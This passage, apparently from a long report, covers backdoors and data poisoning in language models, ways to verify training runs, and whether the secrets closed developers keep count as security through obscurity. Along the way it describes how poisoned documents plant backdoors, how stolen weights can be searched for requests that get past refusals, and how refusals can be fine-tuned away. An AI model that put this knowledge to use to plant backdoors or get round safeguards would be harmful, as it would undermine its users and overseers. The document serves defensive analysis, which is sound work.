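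### Backdoors in models that people use

Nobody has publicly shown that a widely used model contains a harmful backdoor planted in its weights, and Semgrep knew of no such case in July 2026. Matsuoka reviewed evidence up to August 5, looking for cases in which an attacker hides a dormant instruction in an AI system, activates it later and causes widespread damage. He found each of these steps in experiments or separate incidents, but no case that included all of them.

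Childress and colleagues report that Guardian, a commercial scanner, examined 4.47 million versions of models on Hugging Face and flagged about 352,000 issues in 51,700 models. Most publicity went to files that seemed to have a backdoor in their architecture, including one called SoccerTwos, but no public analysis had shown that anyone could trigger these supposed backdoors. The scanner also examined the network's structure, the part an engineer can read, so we can learn little about weights from its findings.

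The lack of confirmed backdoors is weak evidence that none exist, because the strength of that evidence depends on how likely someone would have been to find and report one. If a backdoor would probably have gone unfound or unreported, a person who starts out thinking there is a 5% chance that a certain model has one should lower that estimate only slightly after hearing of no discovery.

| Chance that someone would have found and reported the backdoor | Probability of a backdoor after no report |
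| --- | --- |
| 10% | 4.5% |
| 50% | 2.6% |
| 88% | 0.6% |

The bottom row uses the detection rate from Microsoft's tests, which is too optimistic for a backdoor designed to escape scanners. The top row is probably more accurate for a careful attacker, who might also keep a backdoor unused until it was worth risking discovery. Even if someone noticed strange behaviour, proving intent would be difficult. CrowdStrike measured the insecure code that DeepSeek-R1 wrote for certain groups, but thought an accident of training was the more likely cause.

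Another, more reassuring explanation for the lack of reported cases is that attackers have easier options. Matsuoka notes that a company running a model for its customers can record what they type. Ordinary malware in a model's files can also take over a computer without anyone having to train a network. As long as those methods work, few attackers have a reason to hide anything in the weights.

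## Whether the remedies for compilers work for models

If people can't reliably find a backdoor by examining weights, they can instead check how the developer produced them, as the remedies for the compiler attack do. Reproducible builds let anyone repeat the publisher's work, diverse double-compiling repeats it with independent tools, and bootstrapping starts from a program small enough to read. For a model, all three would require the training data, the code, the settings and every random choice. Most developers of open-weight models don't publish all of these, so outsiders can't apply the remedies to their models.

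### Why two training runs give different weights

A reproducible build of a model would be a training run that anyone could repeat to get the same weight file, bit for bit. Ordinary training is not reproducible in this sense, even if another team has the same data and code.

Randomness is the easiest cause to remove. Training begins with random weights and takes the examples in a random order. A developer can publish the seed, the number that starts the random number generator, so that others can generate the same sequence. But chips from different makers use different generators, so the same seed can still produce different weights. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, avoided this by calculating each random number directly from the seed and its position in the sequence.

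Rounding is harder to control because its effect depends on the order of the steps. A graphics processor (GPU) splits a long sum into thousands of parts and may combine them in a different order each time. *DASH* (2026) reports that repeated calculations of how to adjust a model's weights differed by around 0.0001 unless researchers fixed the order.

Different chips also round at different points. Suppose two chips each keep three digits and calculate 1.01 × 1.01 − 1.02. One rounds the product to 1.02 and gets 0, while the other rounds only at the end and gets 0.0001. Neither chip is faulty, but each training step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so small differences grow. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, trained the same models on three types of NVIDIA GPU, with the same software, random seed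 and settings for repeatable results. The finished models can be about equally accurate and still give very different answers.

### What it takes to repeat a run exactly

Srivastava and colleagues solved this by calculating in high precision and rounding the result after each layer. If the results from two GPUs differ only in the last digits, they will then usually round to the same number. They may not if they are almost halfway between two possible values. For example, if one GPU gets 2.4999 and another gets 2.5001, rounding to whole numbers gives 2 and 3. The trainer therefore records which way it rounded, and an auditor with a different GPU rounds the same way in these close cases.

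With this method, auditors got identical weights for an image model with 23 million weights and for a fine-tuned language model, GPT-2, with 117 million. They had to correct only about 20 to 25 numbers per training step. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and auditing 1.3 to 1.7 times.

If the auditor's weights differ from the trainer's, the two can find where the weights first diverged. Both save a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of the weights at regular intervals during training. They compare the hashes from the middle of the run to find which half contains the first difference, then search that half the same way. With 80,000 saved points, this takes about 17 comparisons. A judge can then rerun the disputed step.

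However, the auditor first has to repeat the whole training run. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) point out in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* that a government doing this for every model would spend as much on computing as all the developers combined.

Some large developers already make their training repeatable for their own purposes. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes software that helps DeepSeek's engineers find errors by giving identical results throughout training and use, with minimal loss of speed. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) cites another approach that slows matrix multiplication by about 20%. But outsiders can't use DeepSeek's software to check its models, because the company doesn't publish the training data.

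The most complete attempt so far is Gensyn's Open-1B, a language model with 1.6 billion weights. Donaghy and colleagues fixed the order of every sum, the rounding rules and the order of the training text so that NVIDIA GPUs, Apple chips and ordinary processors give the same bits. They published the data, the code, a checkpoint every 100 steps and a hash for each of the 80,957 steps. When engineering problems forced several restarts from earlier checkpoints, the team checked that the hashes of the repeated steps matched.

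Training took 28 days on 48 GPUs, so repeating it on a single GPU of the same kind would take more than three and a half years. Gensyn therefore wants volunteers to replay a few steps each. Someone has to assign the steps so that every one is checked. If an attacker had tampered with one step, only a check of that step would reveal it, because the trainer would have calculated every later step correctly from the altered weights. A hundred thousand checks of randomly chosen steps would have about a 29% chance of missing the altered one, while checking each of the 80,957 steps once would be certain to include it.

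Making the run reproducible slowed training to about a fifth of normal speed. Partly for this reason, Gensyn used only a tenth as much text as the Allen Institute used for a comparable model, OLMo 2 1B. Open-1B averaged 25.4 on a set of standard tests, compared with 31.9 for OLMo 2. The audit covers only pre-training, so it would not cover any further training that someone used to turn Open-1B into a chatbot. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026) reports that engineers have since made some reinforcement learning, a common kind of post-training, fully reproducible.

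Open-1B has another weakness that Thompson would have recognized. RepOps, the software library that does its arithmetic, is proprietary, and an altered copy could mislead every volunteer in the same way.

### Checking only part of a run

Choi and colleagues developed a check that uses about 1.3% as much computing as the original training. It relies on the tendency of models to remember a passage best just after training on it. They measure this as

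memorization of a passage = average error on unseen text − error on the passage

The developer gives a verifier the training data and a series of checkpoints. If the developer trained the model on a passage between the fourth and fifth checkpoints, memorization of that passage should jump at the fifth. The verifier can test 1% of the passages and catch a developer who invented checkpoints or left out some of the data.

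The check is much worse at finding secret additions, because the verifier doesn't know which passages to test. Repeating part of the training run can reveal them, but it would miss a modest amount of data added in a few places. Choi and colleagues say that their method can't yet detect inserted backdoors, which is a serious gap because 250 documents can be enough to plant one.

Newer methods replay selected steps exactly. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *ReplayAudit*, consider a company that pays someone else to fine-tune a model. The trainer has to commit to a record of every step before learning which ones the auditor will check. In tests on models with 7 to 14 billion weights, 2,100 replayed steps matched bit for bit. If *k* of *N* steps are false and the auditor checks *s* of them at random, the chance of choosing at least one false step is

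1 − C(*N* − *k*, *s*) ÷ C(*N*, *s*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. If an auditor checks ten steps of a 200-step run, the chance is 5% with one false step and 41% with ten. Sampling therefore works well against a trainer who cuts corners throughout, but poorly against one who tampers once.

Xia and colleagues also tried concentrating the checks on steps with unusual statistics. This cut the time for an equally effective audit by 49% and 67% for two kinds of tampering with the learning rate (how far each step moves the weights). But skipping steps had little effect on the statistics, and detecting it this way took 38% longer than with random checks.

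*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system in which the trainer's computers record a compact fingerprint of the weights at every update and occasionally replay a step. On a model with 2 billion weights, this added at most 19% to the training time. A company could use the system to show, without revealing its training method, that it had trained on no undeclared data. However, the fast version assumes that trainers can't tamper with a scrambled program running on their own computers, and a determined attacker might be able to.

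### Training a second model with independent tools

Wheeler's test suggests a way to catch a tampered training library. A tester could train a second model from the same recipe, using another company's chips and a different training framework, and compare the two weight files.

Two training programs will produce different weight files even if nobody has tampered with either program. Wheeler's comparison requires two compilers that do exactly the same job, and what two training programs do matches only approximately. If the programs also start from different random weights, their files will have almost nothing recognizable in common.

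One solution is to specify the arithmetic so precisely that independent tools must produce the same results. A replacement for RepOps that used the same order of sums and the same rounding rules should reproduce Open-1B's published hashes. This would be a real counterpart to Wheeler's test. Part of the work is already done. Xia and colleagues cite a program called Hawkeye that exactly reproduces NVIDIA's matrix multiplications on an ordinary processor. But the developer has to plan for such a test before training begins.

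For other models, the tester has to compare behaviour. If two honest models give noticeably different answers to 5% of prompts, a tester who tries 10,000 prompts will find about 500 disagreements to investigate. A backdoor with an eight-letter trigger will almost certainly cause none of them. The tester would also have to train several honest models, at full cost each time, to learn that 5% is normal.

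A second model is more useful to someone who already has a suspicious input:

| Source of the backdoor | Likely response of the second model to the trigger |
| --- | --- |
| Documents that the developer secretly added | Normal |
| A tampered training program | Normal |
| Poisoned documents in the published data | The same bad behaviour |

If DeepSeek published R1's recipe, outsiders could also investigate why the model writes less secure code when a prompt mentions Uyghurs. They could train several new copies and check whether those had the same fault. If none did, the cause was probably outside the recipe. If they all did, the cause would be in the recipe, though the comparison could not show whether anyone had put it there on purpose.

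### Where a trusted chain could start

Guix starts from hex0, a program small enough to check by hand. In one respect a model has an even simpler starting point, because training can begin with random numbers that anyone can regenerate. The difficulty is the data, because web pages now contain a lot of text written by earlier models, and developers also use models to write training examples and choose which pages to keep.

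Even Open-1B depends on an earlier model, Llama 3, whose training data Meta has not published. About 13% of Open-1B's data comes from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages that an automatic classifier rated as educational. The classifier learned from ratings that Llama 3 produced. An auditor could replay every step of Open-1B's training and still be unable to explain why the classifier kept one page and rejected another.

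A trusted chain of models could start with text from before chatbots were common, taken from an archive whose date and contents outsiders can confirm. A model trained only on this text would not be derived from any chatbot, although people could still have poisoned the text themselves. Developers could use this model to filter or write training data for a slightly better one, then repeat the process with each new model, much as Guix builds up from hex0. But the early models would do this poorly, and few companies would accept that handicap while their competitors used the best models available.

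Hatta proposes rules for such a chain. If an AI system helps make its successor, a signed log would have to record every checkpoint, every change the system made to the training code, and every dataset it generated or selected. Each change would also have to leave the next version reproducible, which Hatta describes as a research target that no existing design demonstrably meets. Even with a perfect log, nobody could check the first model in the chain by reading it, the way people can check hex0.

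### What outsiders can check in fully open models

Some developers already publish nearly everything a recipe needs. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit in Seattle, released Olmo 3 in November 2025 in versions with 7 and 32 billion weights. It also published the data for each stage of training, the code and intermediate checkpoints. Two Swiss universities and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus in September 2025 in versions with 8 and 70 billion weights. They trained it on about 15 trillion tokens in more than a thousand languages.

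If one of these models behaves oddly in response to a phrase, outsiders can search the training text for that phrase. The Allen Institute provides a tool that links Olmo's answers to matching passages in its data. Researchers can also test successive checkpoints to see when a behaviour appeared, which Højmark and Newman could not do when they noticed GLM-5.3 reasoning about its own training. They can also remove suspicious documents and train a small model to see whether the behaviour disappears, an experiment CrowdStrike could not run on DeepSeek-R1.

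Outsiders can't confirm that a developer has published all of its training data. Donaghy and colleagues point out that anyone who follows the recipe for Olmo or Apertus will get slightly different weights, so they can't tell whether the developer also used a few hundred undeclared documents. Hatta makes a similar criticism of the highest grade in the Linux Foundation's openness framework. That grade requires 17 kinds of material, but having all of them doesn't guarantee that anyone can rebuild the same weights.

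Users of fully open models also give up some capability. In the Allen Institute's own tests, the larger Olmo 3 reasoning model came close to Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3 model of the same size. But the leading open-weight models are much bigger. GLM-5 has more than ten times as many weights as the larger Apertus and 23 times as many as the larger Olmo 3, and it is much better at difficult programming tasks. For now, companies can't see the recipe for the most capable models they can download.

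### What a signature proves

Few users will ever check a training run, but they can easily check a signature. The publisher hashes every file in the model's folder and signs the list of hashes. After downloading the files, the user recalculates the hashes and checks the signature. Changing even one weight would change its file's hash. In 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released a tool for signing models this way.

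A valid signature shows that nobody has altered the files since the owner of the key signed them. It doesn't show what the weights do or that the signer made them. Jia Tan's signatures on the backdoored releases of xz were valid. The students who released Llama 3-V could have validly signed their renamed copy of another team's model.

A provenance record goes further by listing what went into a model, such as the base model, the hashes of the datasets and the version of the training code. If developers kept these records consistently, a company that learned of a fault in one model could find the others derived from it. But the publisher writes the record and can leave things out. A valid hash also doesn't prove the training happened as described, as Xia and colleagues say of their own system, so somebody still has to replay the training.

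### The unexplained numbers in the elliptic-curve standards

A long-running mystery in cryptography illustrates how much a verified origin can achieve. In 2000, NIST published a set of elliptic curves that now help secure much of the web. Each curve came with a seed number, and the hash of that seed fixed part of the curve's equation. According to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), the National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied the seeds without explaining their origin.

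The hash function was meant to prevent cheating, because nobody could choose a weak curve and work backwards to its seed. But the agency could have tried enormous numbers of seeds until one gave a curve with a weakness known only to the agency. Cook (2026), in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, notes that there was some reason for suspicion, since the agency did put a backdoor in Dual_EC_DRBG. Inspecting the seeds could not settle the question, because a seed would look equally random whether the agency had tried one or a trillion. The seed for P-256, one of the most widely used curves, begins C49D3608, which gives no sign of how many others were tried.

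The best available story was that Jerry Solinas, a longtime NSA employee who died in early 2023, had made the seeds by hashing a joke like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise" and had then forgotten the wording. Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, offered a prize for the answer in 2023. Valsorda (2026) reports in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* that a team from Anthropic claimed the prize in October 2026 after its model Claude helped to solve the puzzle.

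The seeds turned out to be the output of drand48, an ordinary random number generator, started from the computer's clock. For P-256, the clock read 01:52:34 UTC on August 16, 1997. The original program tested each 20 bytes of output to see whether they gave a valid curve. Valsorda wrote a separate program that followed the same steps and confirmed the result, so the seeds now have something like a reproducible build.

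It is still unknown why the original program passed over about half of the valid seeds. Even so, the agency would have had little room to cheat. If it could have picked any of the roughly 63 million seconds in 1997 and 1998, and any of the first 16 valid seeds that followed, it would have had about a billion (2³⁰) choices. The best-known proposal for exploiting a hidden weakness needed 2⁷⁰ choices, about a trillion times as many.

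Few specialists had been seriously worried about these curves. The discovery rules out the kind of deliberate selection that people had suspected, but it doesn't prove that the curves have no weakness.

The same approach can remove doubts about the random numbers used in training. Goldwasser and colleagues' cosine network hides its backdoor in numbers that only look random, and another known attack works by choosing the order of the training examples. Choi and colleagues would make the trainer derive the random seed from the data itself:

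random seed = H(H(*d*₁), H(*d*₂), …, H(*d*ₙ), *r*)

Here H is a hash function, *d*₁ to *d*ₙ are the training examples, and *r* is a 32-bit number the trainer chooses. Changing one letter of one example would completely change the starting weights and the order of the data. The trainer could still choose among about four billion values of *r*, but that is probably far too few to build in a hidden pattern like the cosine network's.

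### When the recipe contains the backdoor

The program that made the elliptic-curve seeds was short and left its user little to choose except the time. A model's recipe leaves far more room for an attacker. Open-1B's dataset contains 332 million documents, so 250 written by an attacker to plant a backdoor would be less than one in a million. Volunteers who replayed the training would get exactly the published hashes, and the model would still have the backdoor.

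The developers of these methods recognize the problem. Xia and colleagues say that their audit isn't meant to catch harmful examples already in the agreed dataset. Donaghy and colleagues accept that an audit doesn't remove a model's biases, but say that it lets an auditor be certain which biases may be present. That claim seems too optimistic, because Draganov and colleagues' experiments showed that an auditor could know every document in a dataset and still not foresee its effect.

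After a compiler passes Wheeler's test, a team of programmers can still read its source, but only AI systems could read 332 million training documents. They would probably catch crude poisoning, such as a strange phrase that is always followed by gibberish, but would be much less likely to catch subtler poisoning.

Verified training would still make an attack riskier for the attacker, who could no longer use secret data or a tampered training program and would have to leave the poisoned documents in a published dataset. If someone later discovered the trigger, investigators could search for the documents that contained it, find out who had supplied them, and retrain the model without them. For most open-weight models, nobody outside the company can search the training data.

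## What security through obscurity means, and which secrets of closed models fit it

The developer of a closed model hides its training data and weights, and often its standing instructions, misuse filters and full written reasoning. Critics sometimes call all of this security through obscurity, but the rule against obscurity doesn't forbid all secrets, since every password is a secret.

### Kerckhoffs and the code dictionary

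The rule goes back to *La cryptographie militaire*, an article Auguste Kerckhoffs published in a French military journal in 1883. Kerckhoffs thought the army trusted its ciphers far too much. During the Russo-Turkish war, a coded dispatch reached the war ministry while the official in charge of ciphers was away. The minister didn't know the key, so he asked a staff officer to try reading the dispatch without it, and the officer succeeded within a few hours.

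Kerckhoffs set out six requirements for a cipher that many commanders would use for years. It had to be unbreakable in practice, work over the telegraph, need only one person to operate it, and be easy to use. The system also could not depend on secrecy, so that it could fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. The key had to be something people could remember without notes and change whenever they liked.

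Kerckhoffs used "the system" to mean the tables, dictionaries and machines, as opposed to the key. He objected to the army's code dictionary because too many people had a copy. Even if none of them was a traitor, the enemy could capture a copy in any battle. If 100 officers each have a 1% chance of losing their copy in a year, the enemy has a 63% chance of getting at least one. Kerckhoffs wanted a method that the army could teach openly in its schools and that neighbouring countries could copy.

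Kerckhoffs's principle now means that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Designers who follow it assume the enemy knows the design, but they don't have to publish it.

The mathematician Claude Shannon made the same assumption in 1949, and people often quote it as Shannon's maxim, "the enemy knows the system." In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems*, Shannon considered the objection that a real enemy often doesn't know the system. He replied that the assumption is pessimistic and therefore safe, and that it is realistic in the long run because someone will eventually find the system out.

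He also pointed out that uncertainty about the design can count as part of the key. If an enemy has to work out which of 1,000 equally likely designs an army uses, that adds log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, to the length of the key. The army could get the same benefit by making its random key 10 bits longer, and it could change those bits after a leak without replacing any machines.

### Flaws that nobody mentions

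Programmers took up the phrase "security through obscurity" around 1990. In CERIAS's *Security Through Obscurity*, a co-author of the handbook *Practical Unix Security* accepts some of the blame for spreading it. Programmers often applied the phrase to a slightly different habit. Its entry in the Jargon File, a dictionary of hackers' slang, describes companies that ignore the holes in their operating systems and trust that nobody will find them.

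*Security Through Obscurity Considered Dangerous* (Bellovin and Bush, 2002) argues that hiding a flaw makes it less likely to be fixed and more likely to be exploited. Attackers gain status by sharing flaws, so the knowledge spreads among them anyway. If security professionals keep quiet, defenders may be the last to know. Bellovin and Bush thought such secrecy had probably delayed better protection for the internet's domain name system. They did support giving a manufacturer a short warning before publishing a flaw, so that it could prepare a fix.

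### Three uses of secrecy

The burglar alarm from earlier can illustrate three practices that people often confuse:

- **Relying on secrecy alone.** The alarm has an unprotected off switch behind a painting, and the owner hopes no burglar will look there.
- **Adding secrecy to sound protection.** The alarm needs a code to turn it off, and the owner also avoids showing visitors the wiring plan.
- **Keeping a key secret.** The owner tells nobody the code.

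Only the unprotected switch is security through obscurity in the sense that engineers reject. Hall and colleagues accept that hiding the design of a well-protected system can make it harder to attack. But they object to relying on secrecy, partly because decades of experience suggest that secrecy indirectly leads to weaker designs.

*Security by Obscurity*, from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), gives two reasons why a key makes a better secret than a design. People can easily use different keys in different places, which limits the damage when one leaks, but varying a design is hard. They can also calculate how long a random key would take to guess, but nobody can do this for a design. Shannon also wrote that a key should be small, because it has to reach its user by a route that nobody can intercept.

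A good key is also independent of the design, so someone who steals the code for one alarm learns nothing about the codes for others. Encryption still requires people to guard the keys. Bellovin (2009) describes this as a trade in which people accept the risk of losing a few keys because keys are easier to protect than many kilometres of cable.

### When disclosure helps the defenders

Soldiers have long believed in secrecy, and they aren't obviously wrong. To reconcile their view with programmers' support for openness, the law professor Peter Swire asked how much disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (Swire, 2004) arranges the answers in a grid.

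| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military | Information sharing |

The case for publishing is strongest in the open-source category and weakest in the military one. Which category a secret belongs in depends largely on whether attackers can keep trying. Swire (2001), in *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, gives the example of a pit covered with leaves. It may catch the first intruder, but later ones know where it is and walk around it. A hidden camera stays useful longer because an intruder can walk past it without learning anything.

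Anyone with an account can send a closed model thousands of requests, and each refusal reveals a little about what its filters block. The developer should therefore expect people to work out what the filters block. Keeping the details of monitoring secret makes more sense when the developer quietly records suspicious requests and closes the account later, because users can't easily tell which requests were flagged.

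Swire found disclosure most useful when a system has many outside users, nobody can warn only the friendly users, and nobody has the authority to order a repair. All three conditions hold for open-weight models. The developer of a closed model can repair it for every user at once, so its customers need the details less.

### Anderson's equivalence argument

Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, asked whether openness helps attackers more than defenders. He first published his answer in 2002, in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems*. Under ideal conditions, it helps both equally. The fuller account by Anderson, in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, starts from how testing improves a program. If bug *i* has failure rate *Eᵢ*, the chance that it survives *t* hours of random testing is

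e^(−*Eᵢt*)

Testers find the common bugs early and leave a long tail of rare ones. Adding up the rates of the remaining bugs gives, over a wide range of *t*, a total failure rate of about

*E* ≈ *K* ÷ *t*

where *K* depends on how good the code was at the start. If *K* is 50 and testers have put in 10,000 hours, an attacker should find a flaw about once every 200 hours.

Now suppose that hiding the source code makes every bug λ times harder to find. With λ = 5, the 10,000 hours of testing achieve only as much as 2,000 hours would have with the source. More flaws therefore remain, enough for someone with the source to find one every 40 hours. But the attacker doesn't have the source either and finds flaws five times more slowly, so the two effects cancel out and finding a flaw again takes 200 hours.

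The argument assumes that there are many independent bugs, that people find them at random, and that someone fixes each one immediately. Anderson's main interest was in what happens when these assumptions fail:

- Repairs take time. One study found that IBM fixed bugs in its mainframe operating systems the eighth time that users reported them.
- Bugs can be related. Few outsiders studied the processors that protect bank card PINs for about 20 years. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others quickly found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective.
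- Very rare bugs favour the attacker, who needs only one. If a system has a million bugs that each take a billion hours to find, an attacker will find one in about 1,000 hours. A defender who spends a million hours has only about a 0.1% chance of finding that same bug.

Closed models also break the symmetry because the developer has white-box access and the attacker doesn't, so λ slows only the attacker. In the example, the attacker would need 1,000 hours instead of 200. Publishing the weights would offset this only if outsiders raised the total testing fivefold and somebody fixed what they found. Anderson thought outsiders could easily contribute that much testing to a popular program. Nobody has measured λ for a language model, and repairs to published weights are much less reliable than repairs to software.

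### Six things a closed developer hides

Kerckhoffs's principle suggests testing each secret by asking what would stop working if it leaked, and whether the developer could replace it so that the leaked copy became useless.

| Secret | What fails if it leaks | Can the developer replace it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| System prompt | Very little, if it is well written | Yes, in minutes |
| Misuse filters | Attackers can practise on a copy unobserved | Yes, by retraining, though old weaknesses may remain |
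| Training data | Privacy and commercial advantage | Not for a model it has already trained |
| Safety tests | Later scores mean less | Yes, by writing new questions |
| Reasoning text | Commercial advantage | No, but later reasoning can stay hidden |
| Weights | Every safeguard that depends on the developer's service | No, because the leaked copy still works |

A system prompt is the instructions that a developer places before each conversation. Users often get models to recite it, and Anthropic publishes the system prompts for its own chat apps. A company is relying on obscurity if it puts a password in its system prompt, or a rule that works only while users can't read it.

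Misuse filters are usually separate models that check requests and answers. Their general method can be public. In early 2025, Anthropic described how one of its filters worked and invited the public to try to get past it, but didn't release its weights. Four people passed all eight levels of the challenge, which showed the company where the filter was weak. Keeping the weights secret is a reasonable extra obstacle, because someone with a copy could try millions of requests without risking an account ban. But a filter that works only because nobody has tried hard to fool it fails Kerckhoffs's test.

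Secrecy about training data does little for security. Developers have other reasons for it, including privacy, copyright lawsuits and competition. Personal records need protection whether or not the model is secure. Hiding the rest mainly hinders people trying to find out why a model misbehaves.

The exact questions in a safety test are something like a key, and the method is the design. If the questions leak, a developer can train a model on them, deliberately or by accident, and the model's score will no longer mean much. Test writers can replace the questions, though good ones are expensive. A test that stops working once people know its method was already weak, and outsiders need to know the method to judge what a good score is worth.

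Closed services often show a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the full text. The main benefit to the developer is commercial, since rivals could use the full text for distillation. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that the three companies share information to detect such copying. Hiding the text may also deny attackers some hints about how the model decides what to refuse. But it also prevents outsiders from studying the text the way Højmark and Newman studied GLM-5.3's reasoning about its own training.

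### Whether weights are a key or a design

An attacker who knows a closed model's architecture, training method and filters still can't run the model without its weights, and training an equivalent would take skill and a great deal of computing power. In this respect the weights are like a key, and developers guard them like one, by limiting who can access the files and recording who does. Kerckhoffs did not object to this kind of access control.

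But weights lack most of the qualities of a good key. A 128-bit key takes up 16 bytes, while a model as large as GLM-5 takes up about 1.5 terabytes, nearly a hundred billion times as much. This size does make weights slower to steal. At one megabit per second, copying them out of a data centre would take about 139 days, whereas a key could be copied almost instantly. Developers can therefore make theft harder by limiting outgoing traffic, and Anthropic announced limits of this kind in 2025.

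The weights also have to be in many places at once, because every group of machines that runs the model needs a copy. Kerckhoffs had the same complaint about the code dictionary. Encrypting the files helps because the developer can then guard a small key instead of the files, which is the trade Bellovin describes. But a processor has to decrypt the weights to calculate with them. Some newer chips keep data encrypted until it is inside the processor, which reduces a thief's opportunities but doesn't eliminate them.

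The most important difference between model weights and an alarm code is what happens after a theft. Changing a stolen code makes it worthless to the burglar, but training a new model doesn't stop the stolen one from working as well as it did before. In this respect, losing weights is more like losing a secret design.

Stolen weights, like a leaked design, can also help an attacker against other models. The next version of a closed model may come from the same base model, so an attacker could search the stolen copy for requests that get past its refusals, then try them on the new version. Zou and colleagues showed in 2023 that requests found this way on open-weight models sometimes worked on closed models from other companies.

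Model weights are more like the message a cipher protects than like the cipher's key or design. A general encrypts a letter to keep its contents from the enemy, and nobody calls that obscurity. The weights are likewise what is being protected, and the passwords and encryption keys around them serve as the keys. Changing the weights after a leak therefore doesn't help, just as writing a new letter doesn't make the enemy forget the old one.

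Messages and model weights both lose value with time. Some of Kerckhoffs's contemporaries thought a cipher only had to last three or four hours, because military orders were soon out of date. He replied that some messages matter for much longer, such as a report from a besieged city to the army coming to relieve it. A stolen model may lose most of its commercial value within months, once rivals release something as good, but if it can help people make biological weapons, it will still be able to do so years later.

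Guarding the weights is not security through obscurity, because a developer could publish its security arrangements and let outsiders test them while still keeping the weights secret. It would rely on obscurity if its defences depended on thieves not knowing how it guards its servers, or if it used secrecy to hide known faults.

A closed model's safety measures can still all fail together if its weights are stolen. The model may have refusals, filters and a team that bans abusive users, but a thief who runs it elsewhere escapes the filters and bans immediately, and can remove the refusals by fine-tuning. Hall and colleagues recommend that AI developers state clearly what their systems do not protect against, and this dependence on secret weights belongs near the top of such a list.

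### Safeguards meant to survive publication

A safeguard that fully passed Kerckhoffs's test would still work after the weights were public. Refusals fail because they leave the dangerous knowledge in the model. The alternative is to keep the model from ever learning it.

The Chinese company Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it published in November 2026. The Next Web reported that Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data, which cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. This doubled the number of tasks the model failed, but erased only about a sixth of its improvement over its predecessor, which scored 33%.

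The result is modest, plausibly because finding a vulnerability takes much the same skills as finding any other bug, and a model can learn those skills from ordinary programming text. Moonshot could hardly remove that text and still have a good coding model. A user could also try to restore the missing material by fine-tuning, and the test scores don't measure how much work that would take.

Filtering seems to work better for dangerous biology, which may depend more on specialized facts. In 2025, Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights on text from which they had filtered material related to biological threats. They then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models further on such material. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training on 300 million tokens, over ten times as much as safeguards added after initial training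 had withstood. Filtering didn't hurt performance on unrelated tasks. But the models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for instance through a search tool.

Filtering also requires somebody to label the dangerous documents, and a few missed ones might be enough for a large model to learn from. Alex Cloud, who also led the work on subliminal learning, and colleagues proposed a way around this in 2024 called gradient routing. The developer sets aside some of the weights for the dangerous subject. During training, each weight changes according to

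new weight = old weight − *m* × adjustment

For a document on the dangerous subject, *m* is 1 for the reserved weights and 0 for the rest, so training on it changes only the reserved weights. The developer deletes those weights before publishing the model. Unlabelled dangerous documents also tend to affect mainly the reserved weights, because those already handle the subject.

Igor Shilov, Cloud and colleagues tried an improved version in 2025 on a small model trained on Wikipedia, with biology as the subject to remove. When some of the labels were wrong, it removed biology with less damage to other knowledge than filtering did. Restoring the biology knowledge took seven times as many fine-tuning steps as it did after an earlier method that tried to make a finished model forget. That may still be a small number of steps, and a result from a small model doesn't show what would happen with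 one as large as Kimi.

A developer could use this approach to publish the reduced model and offer the complete one to approved laboratories. It would then have a smaller secret to guard, but it still couldn't replace that secret after a leak. In a statement published by Anthropic in July 2026, Amodei wrote that guardrails are very difficult to apply to open-weight models, but that research by AE Studio and Anthropic on modular training might make such models safer. He wanted testing before release to determine how much risk remains.

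These safeguards can work even when attackers know exactly how they are built, because undoing them takes time, data and expertise. Kerckhoffs set a similar standard. He conceded that a cipher with a published method could not be mathematically unbreakable, and asked only that it be unbreakable in practice.

### Who should hear about a flaw, and when

The rule against obscurity allows some people to hear about a flaw before others. Hall and colleagues distinguish full disclosure, where the finder publishes everything immediately, from coordinated disclosure, where the finder tells the developer privately and publishes after a delay. Most security researchers favour a graded process of this sort, provided it ends in publication.

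In an unusually serious case in December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had discovered mathematical flaws in cryptographic methods on which internet security partly depends. These flaws are as old as the methods themselves. The companies had told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They urged people to move to the newer post-quantum standards, which the weaknesses don't affect, and brought forward their own move, planned for several years away, to the first half of 2027.

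The companies named no algorithm, and Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that they won't publish their methods. According to Ma (2026) in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*, they have also restricted access to the research.

Anthropic had been much more open about earlier findings. L'Orient Today's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos puts cryptography to the test* reports that these were theoretical weaknesses in two algorithms and posed no threat to systems in use. One was an attack on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme that nobody had yet deployed. Cryptography Engineering's *Some thoughts about Anthropic’s new cryptanalysis results* explains that the attack roughly halved the scheme's bits of security, so breaking a 128-bit version would take about 2⁶⁴ steps instead of 2¹²⁸. Publishing the attack let designers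 reconsider HAWK before anyone depended on it.

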